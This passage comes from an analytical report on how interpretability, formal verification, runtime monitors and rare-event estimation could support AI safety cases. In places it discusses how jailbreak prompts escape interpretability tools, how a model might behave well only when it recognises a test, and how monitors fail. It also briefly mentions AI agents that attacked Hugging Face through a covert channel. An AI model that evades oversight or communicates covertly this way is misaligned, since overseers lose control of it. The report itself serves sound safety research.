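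An autoencoder describes activations without explaining how the network computed them. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for that layer. Language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens (words or parts of words), and MLP layers, which process the information at each token separately. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced the MLPs with cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.

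The team, at the AI company Anthropic, did this for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The research model's largest dictionary had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active at each token. Haiku's largest had 30 million, with an average of 235 active. The remaining error was about 11.5% of the original signal for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku.

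When the team ran the research model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The team left out prompts that the original model got wrong or completed with more than 80% confidence, so the match rate on ordinary text would probably be higher. Even so, a replacement that disagrees with the original this often can't serve as a general model of it.

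### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues therefore built a corrected replacement model for one prompt at a time. At every layer, they added back the difference between the replacement's output and the original's. They also fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, at the values the original model had computed. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original by construction, so the match is not evidence that the features are the right ones.

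With these values fixed, the influence of one feature on a later one is a simple product,

influence of s on t = (strength of s) × (weight from s to t),

and the influences on a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a feature receives 1.0 from one earlier feature, 0.6 from another and 0.4 from an error term. Its input is 2.0, and a fifth of that has no explanation. An attribution graph draws these influences as arrows from the prompt, through the features, to the output. Error terms have no arrows leading into them, so any path that reaches one ends there.

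A full graph can have millions of arrows. Pruning the weakest parts typically removes nine-tenths of the features and other nodes, but loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. Researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups have since worked with Anthropic to reproduce and extend the method, according to Neuronpedia, a site that hosts interpretability tools.

Addition is a clear example. When Haiku completes 36 + 59, one set of features represents the rough size of the sum. Another represents the fact that adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 gives a number ending in 5. Later features combine the two into 95.

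### Testing a graph by intervention

A graph describes the replacement model, which may work differently from the original. To check the graph, researchers change a feature's strength in the original model and see whether the effect matches the graph's prediction.

For the sum above, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for "ends in 6". The model then answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for "ends in 9" should give 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed which part of the answer depended on these features, but not what the new answer would be.

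In a broader test, they removed features one at a time and measured the effect on later features. The graphs' predicted ranking of these effects had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual ranking, where 1 would be perfect. They also made the same change in the replacement model and the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew over further layers, and the predicted size of an effect could be badly wrong. The predictions are therefore weakest for the final output, which is what a safety engineer mostly wants to know about.

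### What the graphs leave out

The team estimated that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts it tried. One reason is that the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't explain why the model attends where it does. For example, Haiku correctly chose option B in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph linked this answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but not to anything that identified 1945 as the right year, because the model had made that choice through attention. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added an explanation of attention to the graphs.

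The error terms are a bigger problem for safety. In one test, a user asked in deliberately garbled spelling for malware that searches for passwords, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the cause of the refusal. The transcoder was trained on ordinary text and reproduced this strange prompt poorly. People who try to get past a model's safeguards often write strange prompts, so the graphs may be least complete for the prompts that matter most to a safety engineer.

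Graphs also show only active features. In one circuit, features for familiar people suppress "can't answer" features, and the model answers. The suppressed features are missing from the graph, so a researcher has to suspect that one should have been active before adding it. Fault trees consist largely of such absences, since a typical basic event is a pump that doesn't start.

### Features that change with context

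Features may lack the fixed function that makes a pump's failure record useful. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and larger dictionaries tended to divide the concept more finely. They grouped related features by hand, but the right grouping depended on the prompt.

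Labels can be wrong even for simple features. The team first mistook the feature for "6 plus 9" for one that covers any sum ending in 5, because the example texts fit both descriptions. They found the mistake by plotting the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. No such complete set of cases exists for a feature labelled "harmful request".

The connections between features also depend on context. Because millions of features share the same activations, two features can have a strong connection even if they are never active together in ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference and filter it out using statistics on which features are active together. The filtered connections are much easier to interpret, and filtering is reasonable for explaining normal behaviour. But an unusual input might activate both features at once, and the filter would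 have removed a connection that matters for that input.

### Comparison with simpler methods

If features are the network's real components, they should be useful for practical tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by trying to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2, an open model with nine billion parameters. They compared detectors that used only one or a few features from a sparse autoencoder with other methods. The simplest of these was a linear probe, a weighted sum of all the activations at one layer, with weights learned from labelled examples.

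The team trained both on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. The test set included unfamiliar jailbreaks (wordings designed to get past a model's safeguards) and harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request to repeat a harmful text in capital letters. The team expected the features to do better on this set because a few meaningful concepts should carry over to new prompts more reliably than a mixture of thousands of activations.

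Instead, the linear probe generalized better. Even on the new set, it ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. No single feature could fit the training data. About twenty features together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Retraining the autoencoder on conversations closed about half of the gap.

The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction, which omits the unexplained error. On familiar test prompts, this probe scored 0.0018 lower than a probe on the original activations. On the new prompts, it scored 0.048 lower, a gap about 27 times as large. The error had looked unimportant because performance on the familiar prompts barely depended on it.

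Smith and colleagues offered several explanations, including that "harmful intent" may not be a single concept for the model. They did find features useful for spotting flaws in the data. One feature that seemed to separate harmful from harmless prompts was responding to question marks, since only the harmless set contained questions. The team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority but kept them as one tool among several.

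Other groups have had similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match the apparent advantages of sparse autoencoders, including their ability to expose flawed data. In a post about the work, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong rival method. They also warn that a lower reconstruction error may not make a dictionary more useful.

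Researchers can't normally compare a sparse autoencoder's dictionary with the true features, because nobody knows what those are. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by generating artificial data from features they had chosen. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. This is a poor result for a method meant to find components, although real activations may be easier or harder to decompose.

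### Networks trained to have few connections

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to take apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on computer code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

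The OpenAI team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of neurons and other nodes, that could still do it. They froze every other node at its average value and required the circuit to give the right answer a probability of about 86% on average. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

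The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention layer finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model produces the matching mark.

A second circuit determines whether a list ends with one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and the model writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the same two brackets give only 0.05, and the model closes one. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the complete model. It also occurred in ordinary models of similar ability. In the same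 way, they found that an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list can also make the model fail.

This is probably the closest interpretability has come to a mechanistic model in the engineering sense. The average plays the role of stress, and the threshold plays the role of strength. If engineers knew how often lists of each length occur in use, they could estimate how often the model would fail for this reason without waiting for failures. The estimate would cover only this failure mode and wouldn't show that the model had no others.

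Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because current chips are designed for dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits simple, and they don't expect to train a leading model this way. People also had to do much of the analysis. Each of the three circuits they explained in detail took about a day of a researcher's time. The parts of the bracket circuit had about 1,500 connections to the rest of the model, and the explanation uses only a few of them.

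To work around the compute that sparse models need, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to produce the other type. A similar change on a different task had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest building a bridged model for a narrow subject such as deception, as evidence for a safety case.

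*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model. If this holds up, it would weaken the objection that a weight has no function of its own, at least in sparse models. But the paper also notes that one weight can contribute differently to many circuits. A failure record for a weight would then apply only to a particular circuit.

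### Explanations that pass weak tests

Freezing the other nodes at their averages is a fairly weak test. Suppose a node is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, and that a value of −1 makes the model answer wrongly. The node's average is zero, and at zero it has no effect, so a researcher who freezes it there will conclude that it doesn't matter.

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, is stricter. If an explanation treats a node as irrelevant, the researcher must be able to give it any value it takes on other inputs without changing the result. If the explanation treats two values as equivalent, they must be interchangeable. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass this test, and that the first requirement alone was much harder to meet than the weaker test of freezing nodes at their averages. They argue that the weaker test rarely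 makes a circuit look better than it is, since unnatural values should usually harm performance. This is plausible for typical inputs, but a safety argument also has to cover atypical ones.

Testing parts one at a time can also make dangerous ones look harmless. If either of two features is enough to trigger a dangerous response, removing just one won't prevent it. Tests that only ever activate one feature at a time will also miss a response that needs both. Thirty million features form about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ pairs, so a researcher who tested a million pairs a second would need 14 years, and groups of three would take ten million times longer. Fault-tree analysts avoid such a search by calculating minimal cut sets, but researchers can't do this for a network without an accurate rule for how its features combine.

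### The J-space

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic took a different approach that doesn't try to list every part. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a tool called the Jacobian lens, which picks out the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does. The authors call the set of these representations the J-space.

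According to Anthropic, the J-space has a causal role in some kinds of reasoning. Once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. When researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still held normal conversations but lost what Anthropic calls higher-order cognitive functions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which suggests the lens isn't specific to Claude.

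A concept that serves many tasks is closer to a component with a stable function than a feature that covers a few uses of "during" is. Such a concept could also help a monitor, because a model that plans a deception in several steps may need to hold the plan in its J-space. But Anthropic reports that the J-space isn't involved in most of what a language model does, such as speaking fluently and recalling simple facts, so a harmful response learned as a habit might never appear there. Monitoring the J-space may therefore be better for finding deliberate plans than for establishing that a model has no dangerous behaviour.

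### Rare mechanisms in the unexplained part

A dictionary's average error can hide rare events, just as a language model's can. Suppose a dictionary leaves 11.5% of the signal unexplained on normal inputs, and that one input in a million activates a mechanism missing from the dictionary. Even if the error on those inputs is 100%, the average rises only from 11.5% to 11.50009%. Training therefore does little to make the dictionary include such a mechanism, since including it would barely reduce the average error.

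If researchers fully understood a model's behaviour on 99.9% of its inputs and found it safe, the model could still fail on all of the other 0.1%. Without further evidence, they could claim only that it fails on at most one input in 1,000, and about 3,000 ordinary tests without a failure would support the same claim.

The error can still be useful as a warning, which the Crater formula didn't give the engineers working on Columbia. A dictionary's error can be measured on each input, and it was obviously large on the garbled malware request. A developer could have a person check the response whenever the error is unusually high, though many harmless but unusual inputs would also trigger a check. A small error wouldn't guarantee safety. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a perfect reconstruction of the training data could come from a different mechanism and fail on new inputs.

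### How much assurance to expect

Researchers disagree about what interpretability could eventually establish. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared its long-term aim to a medical scan. Developers would check a finished model for tendencies to lie or seek power and for vulnerability to jailbreaks, fix what they found and scan again. Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He also described an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

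Such exercises are a good way to measure how well a scan works, but they are a form of outcome sampling. If a scan found all of 20 planted flaws, it could still miss up to 14% of similar flaws, by the exact zero-failure formula. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 planted flaws, and these would have to resemble the flaws that training produces by accident. AI developers have few confirmed cases of natural deception to learn from, whereas doctors can check a scan against patients whose illness later becomes clear.

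Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team and worked on its autoencoder study, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably detect deceptive AI, because the tools are too imprecise and researchers who find nothing suspicious can't be sure they haven't missed something. He doesn't think testing a model's behaviour is reliable enough either, so he favours using several imperfect safeguards, including interpretability.

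The evidence so far fits Nanda's view better than the hope of a reliable scan. A linear probe takes little compute and already detects harmful requests well, but it needs labelled examples, so it works best for dangers that developers can already describe. A scan that missed 14% of deceptive models would still catch most of them, though its value as an extra safeguard would depend on whether the other safeguards miss the same models. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test might pass every behavioural test but still show signs of this in its activations. This is a reason to expect that scans and behavioural tests would miss at least some different models.

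Leo Gao, who led the work on sparse networks, defends the more ambitious aim of understanding networks completely. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. The bracket circuit supports this argument. A researcher who only saw the model fail on long lists could have proposed several causes, but the circuit pointed to one, which experiments then confirmed. Gao also cites steady progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits.

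Complete understanding is the only one of these aims that would leave nothing unexplained, but it may be impossible. Gao and his co-authors accept that capable models might do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Even if a simple description exists, researchers need a way to tell how close they are to it, and reconstruction error has been a poor guide. A more demanding measure is whether an explanation is accurate enough to help prove a limit on the network's behaviour, but researchers have so far tried this only on very small networks.

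## Proving limits on a network's behaviour

A test shows what a network does on one input, while a proof can cover every input in a specified set, including those nobody has tried. Suppose engineers prove that a network's output stays below 5 whenever its inputs lie between 0 and 1. The guarantee holds however often each input occurs in use, and an attacker who searches that range will find no exception. Testing gives the same assurance only if testers run every possible input, which is feasible only for small programs.

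Proving a limit on a network's behaviour doesn't require finding meaningful features or circuits, because the network's arithmetic is exact and the developer knows every weight. The hard part is following that arithmetic for a whole range of inputs at once.

### Interval bounds

The simplest way is interval propagation. A program works through the network layer by layer and calculates the lowest and highest value each unit could take, given the ranges of the units that feed it. Many networks use the function max(0, z), known as a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Consider a tiny network that computes

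y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

with both inputs between 0 and 1. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and so does the second. Adding the two upper limits gives y ≤ 2.

The bound of 2 is correct but too high. The two differences have opposite signs, so at most one of the ReLUs is above zero, and y is just the distance between the two inputs, which can't exceed 1. Interval propagation misses this because it keeps a separate range for each unit and doesn't track how the units depend on each other. Ignoring dependence can make a fault tree's estimate dangerously low, but here it only raises the bound. Still, if the safety requirement were y ≤ 1.5, a bound of 2 wouldn't prove that the network meets it, even though it does.

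Splitting the problem into cases tightens the bound. If the program halves the range of x₁ and treats each half separately, the bound falls to 1.5. Halving the range of x₂ as well gives four boxes, each with a bound of 1, the true maximum. But the number of boxes doubles with each added input. Halving each range once gives 32 boxes for five inputs, and about 10⁹²⁵ for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 inputs.

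The program can instead split the problem into cases according to which ReLUs are on and which are off. A ReLU passes its input through when it is on and outputs zero when it is off. In each case the network is a linear formula, and standard methods can find its maximum. Only two cases matter in the example: x₁ is larger and y = x₁ − x₂, or x₂ is larger and y = x₂ − x₁. In both, y is at most 1. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases.

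Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. A program can replace each ReLU with a straight line that never falls below it. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2, so

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

Linear bounds, unlike ranges, express each value in terms of the inputs, so the inputs cancel here and give the exact answer without any splitting. In a larger network, the gaps between the linear bounds and the ReLUs add up over many layers, so the leading tools calculate linear bounds first and split only where those are too loose.

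### The ACAS Xu networks

These methods had an early success with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had stored its decisions in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft equipment had enough memory. As an experiment, researchers trained 45 small networks to replace the table, which took up less than three megabytes in total. Each network had 300 ReLUs and took five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scored five possible instructions, which were "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right.

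Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the 3/N rule, even if none had produced a failure, they could only rule out failure rates above one in 500,000. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties of the networks for all inputs in a given range.

Three hundred ReLUs have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of on and off. *Reluplex* extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear inequalities, to delay choosing between these combinations. The algorithm temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input, then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits a ReLU into on and off cases only if the ReLU still needs repair after five attempts. The team often found that after the algorithm split about a tenth of the ReLUs, bounds on the values of the rest determined whether each was on or off.

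Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on a single network and others on most of the 45. They proved one property for all 42 networks they checked it on: within set ranges of distance and speed, the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. Proving another property for 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing, and the program ran out of time on the other four. For one network, the program found an input where the advice disagreed with the original table, a discrepancy that simulations had already shown. The team planned to correct it by retraining.

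The size of the input range greatly affected how long a proof took. For one test input, the program took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 in the inputs would alter the advice. For changes of up to 0.1, it took four hours. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

One of the failed properties was poorly specified. It required that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The program found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks it checked, but the researchers later decided this behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. Even for a network with five inputs and five outputs, the engineers had not written down exactly what they wanted.

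The proofs also covered only the network's advice. To show that aircraft stay apart, engineers would also need a model of how the aircraft move after receiving that advice. The program used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so Katz and colleagues could not fully guarantee its results.

### What verifiers can handle now

Since 2020, researchers have compared programs of this kind, called verifiers, in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 verifiers and 3,618 problems on 553 networks. The networks have between about 100 and 138 million parameters (weights and other learned numbers). Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit. A verifier earns ten points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong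 answer.

The ACAS Xu problems are now easy. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported that three verifiers solved all 186 of them, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. The table gives the 2025 results for α,β-CROWN, which won in both 2025 and 2026. It combines linear bounds with splitting and runs mostly on graphics processors.

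| What the verifier had to check | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu gives suitable advice | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Estimates of an aircraft part's remaining life respond sensibly to sensor readings | 60,000–262,000 | 39 | 23 | 0 |
| A text classifier gives the same answer for reworded sentences | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Predicted settings for a power grid stay close to its physical limits | 4,000–680,000 | 58 | 5 | 6 |
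| Small pixel changes don't alter an image's label (100 classes) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| The same for larger images (200 classes) | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |

The undecided image problems make the verifier look somewhat worse than it is, because its developers proposed both sets of image problems and left out cases that a simple method could prove. Most of these properties apply only to a small region around known inputs. A proof that slight changes to one photograph won't change its label doesn't show that the same is true of another photograph, or that the original label was right.

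The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. For the competition's largest network, an image classifier, some problems allow changes to only one pixel, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to bound because they use more complicated functions than ReLUs. The competition's two image transformers have two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible. Gemma 2, the open language model in Google DeepMind's study of sparse autoencoders, has more than 100,000 times as many parameters.

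Another way to keep a proof manageable, used for the text problems, is to verify only part of the system. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier examines only the much smaller network that classifies the list. For each original sentence, researchers generate rewordings, find the smallest box that contains all their lists, and use the verifier to check whether every point in the box gets the correct label. The proof doesn't cover rewordings whose lists fall outside the box.

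### Errors in the verifiers

A proof can be wrong if the program that produces it is faulty. The competition includes SoundnessBench, a set of problems whose designers hid a counterexample in each one, so any proof must be wrong. In 2025, the verifier α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its own team had designed the set. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA reported 18. The competition scored these proofs as correct, and Kaulen and colleagues suggested using the known answers in future competitions.

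On the 200 problems with 100-class images, the verifier NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples, so they must have contradicted each other on at least 19 problems. This is probably because NNV includes a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Engineers making a safety case would need to know whether a guarantee was certain or only probabilistic.

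Rounding can also make the same input violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, because the two machines add numbers in a different order. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore be slightly wrong for the network as it runs. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for checking counterexamples in 2026, but they acknowledge that borderline cases will still depend on the hardware and software.

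Using two verifiers would catch some errors, but the best ones have converged on similar methods and may share mistakes, as separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Two researchers at Stony Brook University took two months to build the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition, and Anthropic's Claude Code did most of the work. It would be safer for the verifier to write out its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check, which the competition's organisers have made a long-term goal.

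### How aviation regulators are approaching neural networks

An aircraft maker needs more than a verified property before it can put a network into service. Ordinary aviation software starts from written requirements, and engineers trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. They can't do this for a network whose behaviour comes from its training data. SAE International's 2021 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, examined why engineers couldn't rely on existing standards for AI.

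SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, formed a joint committee in 2019 to write a new standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning. The draft went out for public comment in August 2025, when the committee was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). A supporting study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning has a target date of June 2027, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114* page.

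The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to meet the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the first proposal covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

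In a paper for a 2026 meeting of aviation authorities, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its "declared operational domain", EASA's term for the operating envelope. The evidence includes requirements, robustness tests, controls on training data and monitoring of performance in service, and it must connect to the safety assessment of the whole aircraft. Formal proof can contribute, but the agency does not rely on it alone.

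Proofs and test results both apply only inside the envelope. For ACAS Xu, a few lines of code can check whether distance, angles and speeds are within the proven ranges. It is much harder to check whether a camera image is inside the envelope. Engineers can write down "daylight, dry runway, no snow", but the aircraft would need another network to recognise snow, and that network can make mistakes too.

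### Runtime monitors and simple backups

A runtime monitor lets engineers make a safety claim without proving anything about the network. The network normally controls the aircraft, while a simpler program checks for dangerous conditions and hands control to a simple backup when it finds one. The standards body ASTM International first published a standard for such systems in drones in 2017. The F-16 fighter has a similar system that takes over from the human pilot and pulls up if the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

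Suppose a network flies a drone that must not cross a boundary. The backup can only brake. If the drone's speed is v, its braking deceleration is a and the switch to the backup takes t seconds, the monitor has to act when the distance to the boundary falls to

d = vt + v²/(2a).

At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the drone travels 10 metres during the delay and 40 metres while braking, so d is 50 metres. If the drone can't accelerate during the delay, it will stop before the boundary whatever the network does. Engineers can replace or retrain the network without redoing this proof.

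The claim now depends on the brakes, the wind and the position sensor. If the network and the monitor use the same sensor, one fault could give both the wrong position. The 737 MAX shows the danger of relying on a single sensor. A cautious monitor can also interrupt so often that the network is of little use.

Runtime monitors work best when engineers can measure the danger with simple instruments and a safe action is always available. Parts of an AI agent's environment meet these conditions. For example, a monitor can detect and block a program's attempt to connect to the internet. Such a rule must also cover every other communication channel, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had communicated through a shared software store. No simple program, however, can tell whether a chatbot's advice will help someone commit a crime. A developer can use a second language model as the monitor,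 which adds a safeguard but not a simple, verified one.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes extending such proofs to much more capable systems. A guaranteed safe system would have three parts besides the AI. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are unacceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee could be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation. In the drone example, the world model is the formula for braking distance, the specification is the boundary, and the verifier is the algebra.

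The main objection is that nobody can specify harm in the open world well enough for a proof. Andrew Dickson made a similar argument in his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He pointed out that a proof applies to symbols, and that its relevance to physical events depends on a model of the world that may be incomplete or wrong. For example, to prove that a protein-design system will never design a toxin, engineers would need a model that predicts what any protein does in the human body, and biologists don't have one.

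*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* offers a partial answer by arguing that the world model doesn't have to be complete, because the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people use the system. Where engineers are unsure, they can err on the side of caution by including more outcomes in the model than could really occur. For the drone, they could assume the strongest wind ever recorded, blowing from the worst direction.

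This answer is convincing for the drone, but less so for a general-purpose chatbot. Engineers can set a limit on the wind in their model because they know what wind can do. If they don't know how people will react to a piece of advice, a cautious model has to include almost any reaction, even harmful ones. The verifier would then reject nearly every answer, and the chatbot would be useless. If engineers narrow the range of reactions to avoid this, they must again rely on judgment about what people will do.

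Ord and colleagues' warning about tiny calculated probabilities applies here too, because the chance that the world model or the specification leaves out something important may be far larger than any limit the verifier proves. At Fukushima, a proof that the plant could withstand a six-metre tsunami might have been correct, but the tsunami that struck in 2011 was much higher.

The proposal therefore looks most useful for narrow tasks with measurable limits, such as controlling a power grid or writing a program to an exact specification. A powerful AI doesn't need to be trustworthy for these tasks, because it can produce a program with a proof that the program meets the specification, and a small checker can accept or reject the proof. If a large network acts directly instead, engineers would also need a verifier that can handle it, and no verifier in VNN-COMP is close to doing that.

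### Shorter proofs from an understanding of the mechanism

General verifiers don't use any explanation of how a network does its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an explanation would shorten a proof. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer and no MLP layers, to name the largest of a few numbers. They then wrote 102 proof strategies that used different amounts of knowledge about how the models work, and compared how much computation each strategy took and how tight a lower bound on accuracy it gave.

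The longest proof runs the model on every possible input. If the model reads four numbers at a time and each has 64 possible values, there are about 16.8 million inputs. If it reads ten, there are about 10¹⁸.

Knowing the mechanism makes most of these runs unnecessary. The models attend most to the largest number and copy the number they attend to, so the main danger is that smaller numbers draw too much attention. A proof can therefore use the most distracting smaller number for each largest number, instead of trying every sequence. If the largest number, the last number in the sequence and the most distracting smaller number are enough to describe each case, about 262,000 cases cover all the four-number sequences.

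Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the model, and that more faithful explanations gave better limits. The shortest proofs generally gave weaker limits because they skipped details that affected the result. The researchers had little success shortening the part of the proof about how the models copy a number to the output.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a way to judge explanations in general. A verifier program takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation, and calculates a worst-case limit on performance. The limit is valid even if the explanation is wrong, because the program checks it against the weights. A poor explanation only makes the limit weak or the calculation slow. This test is much stricter than freezing parts of a network at their average values, which can make a poor explanation look good.

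In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues extended the method to a slightly more complex task, studying networks with one hidden layer that learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their explanation led to a proof that ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Earlier explanations of similar networks had given no useful limit. This is progress in understanding, but a threefold speedup on a task with 14,400 possible inputs is still far from a method that works for large language models.

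Gross and colleagues found that the main obstacle was the accumulation of small errors with no apparent pattern. These errors arise because an explanation never describes the weights exactly. A proof has to cover the worst case, in which every error pushes the output in the wrong direction. Suppose an explanation leaves 100 errors, each of which raises or lowers the score of the right answer by 0.1. In the worst case, they lower it by 10. If their signs are random and independent, they typically change it by about 1.

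If the right answer leads by 3 points, the proof fails, because it must allow for a shift of 10, which would reverse the result. Yet random errors would reduce the lead by 3 or more only about 0.2% of the time. The bound is loose for the same reason as in interval propagation, where the program adds two upper limits that can't occur together. It would be far looser in a large model, because a sparse dictionary can leave more than a tenth of the signal unexplained and the errors pass through many layers.

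Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could analyse a typical case instead of the worst case. An engineer would then estimate how often the errors add up to a wrong answer, instead of trying to prove that they never do.

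## Estimating rare outputs from a network's weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to estimate from a neural network's weights how often the network will produce a dangerous output, roughly as engineers use fault trees to estimate how often a reactor will fail.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the idea with a catastrophe detector, a program that reads a network's output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. Suppose researchers study the detector and find that it returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, as in an AND gate. Each condition holds for one input in a million. If the three are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³, or 10⁻¹⁸. ARC estimates that this calculation would take about 3 million samples, while seeing one catastrophe would take around 10¹⁸.

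Three million samples is the bare minimum, because a million per condition would contain one occurrence on average and none 37% of the time. Measuring each rate to within about 10% takes 100 million samples per condition, still billions of times fewer than 10¹⁸.

The independence assumption matters far more than the accuracy of the three rates. If a shared cause makes the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate. Even if only 1% of each condition's occurrences come from a cause that produces all three, the probability is about 10⁻⁸. Three million samples would then have a 97% chance of containing no catastrophe, so the researchers would probably not notice their mistake.

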